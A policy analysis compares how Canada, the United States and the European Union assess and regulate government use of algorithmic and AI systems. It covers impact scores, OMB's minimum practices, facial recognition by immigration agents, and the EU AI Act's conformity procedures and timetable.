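Officials recalculate an Employment Insurance benefit when new information arrives about the claim. About 300,000 of these cases come in each year, and the number exceeded 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the "no change" files and send the rest to officers.

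The model correctly identifies claims with no change 90 per cent of the time, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The department acknowledges that, in the worst case, the model closes the file of someone who is owed more. The 90 per cent figure appears only in a text box explaining why the impact on economic interests is "little to no". It had no effect on the score, so a model that was right 60 per cent of the time could have received the same 30 points.

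Thirty points out of 126 is 24 per cent, which is Level I, so the department does not need a peer review or a public notice. It checks a random sample of the closed files and recalculates a claim if the claimant asks. But claimants who do not know that a model closed their file have little reason to ask.

Three more points would have put the system at Level II, and the department could have added them by answering yes to the question about vulnerable clients. The payroll department decided that its clients, compensation agents and public servants with pay problems, were particularly vulnerable, but this department decided that people claiming unemployment benefits were not. It also used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain its ratings for how long the effects would last, for the impact on rights, and for the impact on equality and privacy.

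There is no evidence that the department chose its answers to stay at Level I. But peer review starts only at Level II, so a department that underestimates its risks can also avoid the expert who might correct the estimate. The Dutch police did much the same when they classified their crime forecasts as low-risk.

### How a score may steer effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those draws effort away from the others. In their best-known example, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

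A simplified version of the model has two tasks. Each month, the housing agency's project team spends *a* days documenting data tests and *b* days meeting households to learn what a suspension does to them. The team cares about both and values each day of either at 6. Its effort costs it

a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2

The last term means that time spent on one task makes the other more burdensome. The team does best when one more day on either task adds as much value as burden, so a + b/2 = 6 and b + a/2 = 6. It therefore spends four days on each.

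Now suppose that documentation earns points towards a lower impact level, which makes a day of it worth 9 to the team. The first equation becomes a + b/2 = 9, and the team spends eight days documenting and two meeting households. It works ten days instead of eight, but halves the time it spends with the people affected. If a day of documentation were worth 12, the team would stop meeting households altogether. At 9, the public is worse off only if a day with households does more than twice as much good as a day of documentation.

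The result depends on three assumptions: the tasks compete for the team's time, the team cares about the score, and nobody can measure how useful the meetings are. Without the ab/2 term, the reward would raise documentation from six days to nine and leave the meetings at six.

The second assumption is doubtful for many Canadian systems, because a few mitigation points matter only if the department is near the threshold and its system is just above the boundary between two levels. The third assumption needs some adjustment, because the questionnaire also gives points for consultation and appeals. The incentive is therefore more to set up procedures without making sure they work than to neglect ethics in favour of engineering. An appeals process earns the same points whether it takes a week or two years. The published assessments do not record how teams spent their time, so they cannot show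 whether this happens.

Holmström and Milgrom suggested weakening the reward, or giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The second remedy would mean separating data testing from work on rights, but a separate rights team might not notice when bad data causes unfairness. A department could avoid this by letting one team investigate both kinds of risk but scoring them separately.

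### The case for one public score

Officials can defend the single score as simple and comparable, with binding consequences. A department can complete the questionnaire without hiring an ethicist, and the resulting level determines what it must do next. The EU's 2019 guidelines discussed values at greater length but had no mechanism to make an agency consult an expert or keep a human in charge. If there were two separate scores, officials would also need a rule for combining them so that a department knew which set of duties applied.

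The binding consequences are the best part of this defence. The claim about comparability is weaker, given how two departments answered the same question about vulnerability. Simplicity is an advantage, but it does not require letting a low score on one risk fully offset a high score on another. The secretariat could keep the single score and add a rule that any system with a very high impact on rights is rated at least Level III.

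Publication also solves much of the problem of using a single score. Departments release their answers as well as the total, so an outsider can see that the payroll department planned no appeals process and that over half its risk points were for data. But a department's duties depend only on the total, so two systems at Level II get the same safeguards even if one reached that level because its data is complicated and the other because it can take away somebody's income.

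### Changes and compliance

The secretariat circulated proposals for revising the directive in November 2024 and rewrote the questionnaire the following spring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains several questions that would have been useful in the Dutch cases. Departments now have to state whether any variables could be proxies for protected characteristics, whether the training data represent the people the system serves, and whether the system performs differently for different groups. They also have to report whether anyone they consulted raised significant concerns, and what they did in response.

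Departments now have to state whether the programme serves "equity denied groups", and which ones, instead of answering the question about vulnerable clients. This leaves somewhat less room for the disagreement between the payroll and employment departments. A single promise also counts for less because the maximum mitigation score rose from 46 to 77. The 80 per cent threshold and 15 per cent deduction still apply.

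In the same year, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) issued a guide to peer review that covers technical soundness and ethics together. The Button Newsletter reports that older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the revised directive, and that the government was also planning to cut about 40,000 public service jobs. Departments therefore had to complete a longer questionnaire, possibly with fewer staff.

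The questionnaire can help only if departments complete it. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools used by Canadian government bodies, when the federal portal held fewer than 20 impact assessments. Not all of these tools needed an assessment. Some belonged to other levels of government, some were older than the directive, and many did not help to make decisions about individuals. But an outsider could not tell which of the tools without an assessment should have had one.

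In the World Privacy Forum's August 2024 review, *AI Governance on the Ground*, the secretariat's own team describes the assessment as a work in progress. The government published its first general register of federal AI systems in November 2025, with more than 400 entries. Outsiders can now compare the register with the published assessments, but they still have to work out which systems the directive covers.

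## United States federal rules: rights and safety separated in 2024, merged in 2025

Under Canada's single score, good data testing can help make up for a missing appeals process. The United States instead has a list of minimum practices, set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for running federal agencies. An agency that does not follow all of them must stop using the system or obtain a waiver. OMB issued the first list in March 2024 under President Biden and replaced it in April 2025 under President Trump.

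Both versions cover systems that learn from data, however simple, but exclude software that only follows rules written by people. They would therefore cover the hypothetical housing agency's risk score and a statistical tool like OxRec, but not Robodebt's division by 26.

### Two categories in 2024

Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined two kinds of AI that needed safeguards. AI was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and that decision significantly affected their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. A system could be both. OMB presumed this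 of software that diagnoses patients, for example.

Nine practices applied to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting systems, including an impact assessment, testing, monitoring and staff training. Rights-impacting systems had six more, covering matters such as discrimination, consultation and appeals. A dam's control software had to be tested, but the agency using it did not have to offer people downstream an opt-out. The housing score would have needed all fifteen practices. The memo thus listed most value requirements separately but applied the engineering requirements to both kinds of system.

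It also mentioned validity, though only in a footnote. Agencies were to choose a target variable that they could measure reliably and that adequately represented the real-world outcome they wanted. The housing agency would have struggled to justify its use of ten years of lopsided investigations under that standard.

### What changed in 2025

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced the separate rights and safety categories with one, "high-impact AI". It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for these systems.

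| Duty | 2024 memo | 2025 memo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in conditions close to real use; do not use the AI unless tests show benefits and sufficient control of risks | Test before deployment and plan how to reduce risks | Reworded; the rule against use after poor tests is gone |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data; show that AI suits the task better than alternatives | Purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights; compare with existing processes | Reworded; an official must now sign to accept the risk |
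| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development | Same, as part of the impact assessment | Kept |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review "where feasible" | Kept, without the yearly minimum |
| Discrimination | Rights only: look for proxies, compare performance between groups, reduce harmful bias | Describe data on protected groups; look for possible breaches of civil rights law | Narrowed |
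| Consultation | Rights only: consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened, but covers all high-impact AI |
| Staff training | Required | Required | Kept |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not take without extra oversight | Provide oversight suitable for the use | Reworded |
| Public notice | Plain-language description, and timely notice to people likely to be affected | Entry in a public inventory | Notice to individuals dropped |
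| Notice of an adverse decision | Rights only: tell the person | None | Dropped |
| Appeal | Rights only: human review and possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Kept, and covers all high-impact AI |
| Opt-out | Rights only: offer a human alternative, where practicable | None, except in pilots where possible | Dropped |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same grounds | Kept |

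The 2025 memo also changed who decides which systems the rules cover. In 2024, only an agency's chief AI officer could decide that a system on the lists of presumed uses did not belong there, and had to report this to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo, another official can decide this and notify the chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. The new list of presumed uses is also shorter and no longer includes voting infrastructure, most uses in education, the detection of emotions, or recommendations about child custody. Systems for these uses can still be high-impact, but someone has to notice that they meet the definition.

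Small, temporary pilots are now exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them, but agencies should still follow the practices where they can. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot would probably have qualified for this exemption, even though it scored real applications.

The signature requirement is an improvement because an individual must now accept the risk in writing after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. However, the memo does not require agencies to publish the assessment, so an outsider may never learn who signed it. Neither memo's impact assessment requires the agency to name the law that authorises the decision.

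### The merger and the change of policy

The administration said the new rules were meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the slow pace largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, had separately found that agencies and vendors struggled to navigate the growing body of AI guidance on top of existing purchasing rules. A single category also means that an agency running hospitals doesn't have to decide whether a diagnostic tool affects safety, rights or both.

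OMB could have merged the categories without dropping any duties. Some rights duties, such as opt-outs and appeals, make little sense for AI that controls a dam. Yet OMB kept appeals and extended them to all high-impact AI by adding "when appropriate". It could have kept opt-outs and notices of adverse decisions in the same way. The merger also cannot explain why OMB dropped timely notice to people likely to be affected, because that duty had applied to both categories in 2024.

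Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, attribute the differences to a shift from individual rights towards managing risk, and to a lower priority for equity. The 2025 memo never uses the words "equity" or "bias", and it narrows the earlier concern with harmful bias to discrimination that is already illegal. Three weeks after the memo, President Trump ordered the government to move away from disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification, even if unintentionally. That doctrine matters more for algorithms than rules against deliberate discrimination do, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone planning it.

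Under the 2024 memo, an agency using OxRec would have had to assess whether the tool's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, and whether using the score significantly affected the model's performance. Under the 2025 memo, the agency could describe the protected characteristics in its data, find that ethnicity was not among them, and stop there.

Friedler worked on the 2024 memo, so criticism of its replacement is unsurprising, but the article's main conclusion is that the two memos are remarkably similar. The new administration kept the minimum practices and the duty to stop using systems that don't meet them. Friedler and Selbst also accept that some cuts may only have removed repetition, since the 2024 memo had separate instructions for monitoring performance and monitoring discrimination.

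The main effect of the merger itself was to give the public less information. Agencies' 2024 inventories had to show which systems affected safety and which affected rights. Readers now cannot tell from the label "high-impact" whether the risk is a burst dam or a wrongful arrest.

### Validity at the base, values under governance

Two older federal frameworks cover the same mix of requirements without sorting systems into categories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of them, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base, with safety, security, explainability, privacy and fairness resting on it. Accountability and transparency form a vertical block beside them because they relate to all the others.

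NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The other characteristics of trustworthiness depend on these two, but this does not make accuracy more important than privacy. Coston and colleagues similarly argue that a fairness check means little if the score measures the wrong thing.

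Validity is a weaker base than it may appear, because it depends on the intended use. Robodebt's calculation is valid if officials describe its use as "estimating average income", but not if they describe it as "establishing what someone earned in a fortnight". NIST's framework also lets organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate. Friedler and Selbst point out that an organisation with a high tolerance can follow the framework and do very little. OMB's list adds to the framework because it names impacts that agencies must address.

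In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In January 2026, GovCIO Media & Research still described the revision as a task for NIST, aimed at easing regulatory burdens. Deleting those references would not in itself change the framework's treatment of validity as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

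The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own framework in June 2021. It groups questions for managers and procedures for auditors under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Like the Dutch auditors, GAO did not write a separate ethics chapter. It put commitment to values under governance, along with clear goals and compliance with the law. Privacy is under data, human supervision is under performance, and bias is under both.

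This placement lets auditors compare a system's results for different groups when they check performance, then look under governance for the person responsible. The question about legal compliance would also have covered Robodebt's defect, if the auditors had obtained the lawyers' actual advice. GAO's auditors are also more independent than OMB's "independent" reviewer, who can be a colleague from the same agency, because GAO reports to a legislature that can summon officials and cut budgets.

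### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems followed the minimum practices. Early signs suggested that some would be late. Agencies' compliance plans were due by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop, a government technology news site, could find only about 20 when it reported on them.

After the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that had met the requirements. Others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The departments of Homeland Security and Justice lagged behind agencies that had already published updated inventories,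 according to the site's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Reclassifying a system as not high-impact can be correct, but agencies also have an incentive to do it because it removes all seven duties. The number of high-impact systems is a poor measure of risk because it falls both when an agency abandons a dangerous system and when an official decides that a system was never high-impact. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in the 2024 inventory, too many for OMB's small technology office to check each classification.

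Hiring shows how much room there is to interpret "high-impact." Under the 2025 memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions about federal employment, including pre-employment screening. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not qualify. This could be right if a recruiter really makes the decision, since "principal basis" is a demanding test, but it would be wrong if the recruiter reads only the ten applications that the software ranks highest.

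Waivers leave a record. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to provide information about any they grant, and the 2025 memo requires a public summary with reasons. But a department's own policy can allow broader waivers than the memo does. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that Homeland Security issued a directive in October 2026 under which its chief AI officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, even its prohibitions on certain uses. Experts were alarmed. The OMB memo still applies to the department, so waiving OMB's minimum practices requires a written risk assessment, but the department's own prohibitions now depend on one official's judgement.

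An agency can write a suitable procedure for human oversight and still have nobody to carry it out. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### A facial recognition app for immigration agents

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked email in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told its officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The app can search more than 200 million images in government databases, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*.

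Searching so many images is technically demanding. Software that wrongly matches two different people only once in 100 million comparisons would still produce two wrong matches, on average, in a search of 200 million images. The operator can require a closer resemblance, but the software will then miss more people who are in the database. Poor light or an unusual angle makes both kinds of error more likely.

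The best-known finding about accuracy comes from a court case. The online encyclopedia article *Mobile Fortify* reports that the app gave two entirely different names for one woman, and that her lawyers say both were wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but conflicting names for the same person are a warning that an agent could notice without knowing who the person is. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists speed and efficiency as the app's expected benefits, but neither ensures that the name is correct.

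The objections about rights would remain even if every match were correct. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, ICE does not let people decline a scan and keeps the images for 15 years, even if they show US citizens. EPIC led a coalition that called for ICE to stop using the app in the field and objected that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. An internal screening document stated that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the department nevertheless treated this document as sufficient to deploy the app, in tension with its own privacy policy.

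The third finding concerned compliance with the OMB rules. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) both listed the app as high-impact and deployed. The 2025 memo requires an impact assessment before deployment, but FedScoop found in the inventory that ICE was still working on its assessment and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. ICE could point to the April 2026 deadline for documenting the minimum practices, but that is a weak defence. According to the dates in the inventory, the memo was already in force when the agencies deployed the app, and an assessment before deployment is meant to find problems before anyone gets hurt.

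No single official had to answer for all of this. Biometric Update reports that ICE agents send the images to matching systems run by CBP, so ICE cannot correct the matching alone. CBP said its monitoring of the app was sufficient, while ICE said it was still developing its own, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*. EPIC's coalition addressed its letter to the Homeland Security department's chief privacy officer, who is the right person to ask about retention and privacy assessments but does not run the matching systems. The chief AI officer oversees compliance with the OMB memo. The memo assigns responsibility most directly to the person who signs to accept the risk, and that signature belongs in the assessment that ICE had not finished.

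The 2024 memo would have required the agencies to compare the app's accuracy across demographic groups, which is particularly relevant to facial recognition. Its opt-out requirement would probably have made little difference, because agencies had to offer an opt-out only where practicable and could waive the requirement if it caused undue hardship. In any case, a duty to stop using non-compliant AI needs someone to enforce it. In June 2026, two months after the deadline, Biometric Update reported that ICE planned to give local police a face-scanning app for immigration enforcement and apparently intended to rely on existing privacy paperwork.

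### Truthfulness and neutrality as contract terms

In December 2025, OMB added requirements for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) implements an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Models that agencies buy must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

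The word "bias" returned to federal AI policy eight months after OMB removed it, but with a different meaning. In 2024 it mostly meant that a system treated some groups of people worse than others, whereas it now means that a model favours a political position. A model could therefore pass a test for one kind of bias and fail a test for the other.

Truth-seeking is mainly a technical requirement and neutrality a value requirement, so this memo also bundles the two kinds. OMB recognises that their importance varies by system, and says truthfulness will probably matter more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. It does not say what an agency should do when the two conflict. Some readers may see a factually correct answer about an election result or a vaccine as partisan, and an agency that receives a complaint has to decide whether the model was biased or simply accurate.

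The memo applies to nearly every language model that agencies buy, whatever they use it for. It covers a chatbot that gives a museum's opening hours but not Mobile Fortify's facial recognition, which can do far more harm. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the product, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. If they need more, they can request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts to ask the same question about opposing political positions. The requirements expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

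Supporters see this as a condition of public trust. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that Vought presented the principles as a way to build confidence in the AI that agencies buy. This is reasonable, because officials and citizens of every party have to rely on the same government tools. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Agencies need to change those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them.

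The sanction is clearer than in the 2025 rules on high-impact AI. An agency should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that it can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The sanction also falls on the party that can change the model. But evidence of a violation comes largely from the vendor's own tests and from users who happen to notice a slanted answer.

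The General Services Administration, which arranges many federal purchases, issued a broader AI clause for new contracts around the end of September 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that agencies can use it immediately, before formal rulemaking. A few days later, Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the proposal were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

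## The EU AI Act: accuracy and rights in one legal procedure

The American rules cover only federal agencies, and a new administration can replace them with a memo. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a law that binds companies and public authorities in all 27 member states. It is meant to improve the single market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

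The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for others, which it classifies as high-risk. The hypothetical housing agency's score would be high-risk because it helps a public authority decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke an essential benefit. Tools that estimate someone's risk of reoffending are also high-risk if they count as AI. A company can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, but it must document and register that decision. It cannot do this for a system that profiles people.

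### What became of the seven requirements

The Act's preamble restates the expert group's seven requirements from 2019 as non-binding ethical principles and defines all of them except accountability. The fairness principle includes promoting equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, but it covers only those discriminatory effects and unfair biases that EU or national law prohibits.

Several of the seven requirements became binding duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency each have an article. Non-discrimination falls mostly under the data governance article, while privacy still falls mainly under data protection law. Accountability became a duty to keep records and to document which managers and staff are responsible for what.

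These duties do not cover societal and environmental well-being, which the Act leaves to voluntary codes of conduct. In the housing example, the minister could mostly correct failures to meet that requirement. The legislators therefore made the engineering and administrative requirements binding and left the one closest to policy voluntary.

### Seven duties for the provider

Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the housing case, the contractor is probably the provider and the agency the deployer, but an agency that builds its own software is both.

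| Article | What the provider must do | What this could mean for the housing score |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; test against measures chosen in advance | Decide before testing how many wrong suspensions are too many |
| 10. Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state what they are supposed to measure, and examine them for bias | Explain why past investigations are a sound stand-in for overpayment |
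| 11. Documentation | Describe the system before anyone uses it, and keep the description up to date | Record the formula, the tests and the design choices |
| 12. Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Be able to trace how the software produced March's 500 names |
| 13. Transparency | Give the deployer instructions that include accuracy and known limitations | Tell the agency how many high-scoring households had been paid correctly |
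| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Let an official reject a name, and warn against trusting the score too much |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate and consistent level of performance, and resist errors and attacks | Stop the software from reading a missing income record as zero |

The articles address technical matters and rights together. Article 9 covers risks to both safety and fundamental rights, and Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning and may use their own biased outputs as new input.

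Article 10 comes closest to a test of validity, which had no clear place in the 2019 guidelines. The contractor has to state and examine its assumptions about what the housing agency's investigation records measure, but nobody outside the company has to agree with those assumptions before the system goes into use.

### Who checks the provider

A provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service. For nearly all the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, policing and migration, the provider assesses its own system. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that this procedure involves no notified body (an approved outside assessor). Only biometric systems on the list may need one, and their providers can often avoid it by following official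 standards.

In the self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its documentation against the requirements, and verifies its design and development process, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles.

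| Procedure | Who does it | Who checks it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in Articles 9 to 15 | Provider | Provider before use, national regulator afterwards | Correction or withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Conformity assessment | Provider, except for some biometric systems | National regulator, on request or during an investigation | The system may not lawfully go into use; same maximum fines |
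| Daily use, including human oversight | Deployer | National regulator | Correction or an end to its use; same maximum fines |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public deployer | The regulator receives the results but does not approve them | Depends on national law |

The national regulator in the table is the market surveillance authority, which monitors products already on sale or in use. It can demand documents and data, and in some circumstances the source code. The fines are less certain for government than for business, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

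Self-assessment is common in product law, and it is practical here because outside assessors with the right skills are scarce and thousands of public bodies could otherwise wait years for approval. The Act is also stricter than Canada's questionnaire in one important way. A contractor must meet each requirement separately, so excellent data tests cannot make up for missing human oversight.

But the result is still a single mark, and a household that sees it cannot tell how the contractor dealt with bias or what error rate it accepted. The public can look up a little more about many systems in an EU database, but systems for law enforcement and migration go into a section that only authorities can read. OxRec would probably belong in that section, although the Dutch government already describes it in a public register.

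### A separate assessment by the public body

Because the contractor cannot know everything a suspension does to a household, the Act requires most public deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The housing agency would have to describe how and how often it will use the score, which groups this may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will supervise the software, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The agency must consider the contractor's instructions, so a contractor that hides the limits of its data also weakens the agency's assessment.

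This is a sensible division of work, because each party examines what it knows best. The follow-up is weak, because the agency sends the results to the regulator but does not have to wait for an answer, publish the full assessment or abandon the system if the risks are serious. The article is also missing from the list of breaches for which the Act itself sets a maximum fine.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. That saves duplicate work if the earlier assessment is good. The Dutch probation service's assessment left out the service's algorithms, so a cross-reference to it would have added nothing.

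### Product safety and fundamental rights

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation "at heart". Under that kind of law, legislators set general goals, and private standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. If a toy manufacturer follows the relevant standard, for example, the toy gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it meets the requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The manufacturer declares that the toy is safe, and inspectors check some toys later.

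Fundamental rights law starts from the person affected. If the state interferes with someone's private life, it must show that the interference is allowed by law, necessary and proportionate. A court decides whether the justification is good enough. Judges in The Hague stopped the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI because the law behind it did not strike a fair balance, without needing to find an error in the software.

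Suppose that investigators used to wrongly suspend rent money for 80 households a month, and the housing score reduces this to 50. A safety engineer could reasonably call the system an improvement and accept the remaining risk. A judge hearing the case of one of the 50 households would want to know what allowed the agency to stop that family's rent money, and the drop in wrongful suspensions would not answer that question.

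Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit develop this objection in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025). Product safety law works best when experts can measure a danger and agree on a tolerable level. Rights often require weighing competing interests in a particular situation, which a manufacturer cannot do in advance by setting a threshold. In an earlier version of the article, they called the Act a medley of two kinds of law that risked providing too little of both. It could leave engineers with vague duties about rights and give citizens technical paperwork instead of a justification.

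In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise the idea of trust behind the procedure, arguing that the EU equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk in the draft law. The final Article 9 also relies on acceptable risk. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify by whom. For most systems, the provider makes that judgement first.

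Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and found the EU's idea of trust too simple. People's trust also depends on the authority that uses a system and how it behaves over time, so assessing the product cannot create trust by itself. They warn that people may trust systems that do not deserve it or distrust ones that do. Their objection is particularly strong for government, because a housing score can be excellent and correctly carry the CE mark even if the agency that buys it ignores every complaint.

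### The case for one procedure

Defenders of the Act reply, with good reason, that courts usually intervene late. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government gave up averaging. Nobody could have sued over OxRec's swapped formulas before they were discovered. Product law requires someone to look for problems before the system affects anyone, and it creates records that a court, an auditor or an equality body can use later.

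Technical failures and rights violations also often have the same cause. The preamble to the EU's Omnibus lists bias, poor accuracy or robustness, unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency together as risks of AI systems. A contractor with lopsided investigation records may have to solve several of these problems at once. Two separate laws would require it to examine the same data twice, and might let each examiner assume the other had dealt with the difficult part.

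Another reason the Act regulates AI through product law is that the EU has broad powers to harmonise rules for its single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Act leaves existing rights law in place, so a household can still challenge discrimination or the misuse of its data, and the agency cannot defend itself just by pointing to the CE mark.

This defence is convincing for bias and poor data, where engineers can find facts that lawyers need, but weaker for proportionality. No test of the housing score can establish how much hardship a family should have to bear so that the state can recover an overpayment sooner. The procedure works if the provider supplies evidence and somebody with proper authority makes that judgement, but it fails if everyone accepts the provider's declaration in its place.

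### How the standards divide the work

The Act leaves the meaning of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" to technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write those standards. Their joint committee split the Act's combined requirements into separate standards. Accuracy and robustness have one draft standard, and bias has another. Risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and quality management each have their own, while logging, transparency and human oversight share one.

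Separate standards make sense because a cybersecurity specialist need not be an expert on discrimination. But they could again leave validity unchecked. An engineer who tests the housing score for accuracy and a colleague who tests it for bias may both rely on records of past investigations. If neither has to question those records, the score can pass both tests on bad evidence, so the data standard has to connect the two tests.

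The main international standards on risk management treat risk as something that may affect an organisation's objectives, such as a fine or a damaged reputation, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. Under those standards, a company might rate a wrongful suspension as a minor risk because few households complain, even though the affected family cannot pay its rent. The Commission's research centre pointed out this mismatch in 2024, and the mismatch is one reason Europe could not simply adopt the existing standards.

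*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes standards that require minimum tests and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide what fairness requires have the information they need. If standards bodies decide this themselves, engineers and industry representatives make political choices without a democratic mandate, and if the bodies avoid the question, each provider answers it alone. For Smart Check, the proposal would have meant publishing the wrongful-flag rates on several measures and leaving Amsterdam's council to decide which inequality to accept.

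The standards were originally due in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the work and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The standards were still late in July 2026, when legislators gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers recommendations "pending the approval of the harmonised implementing standards". Providers can comply without the standards, but then they have no presumption of conformity and have to justify their own interpretation.

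### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). This was six days before most high-risk duties would have started to apply.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and a duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
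| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as benefits, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already used before the main duties began |

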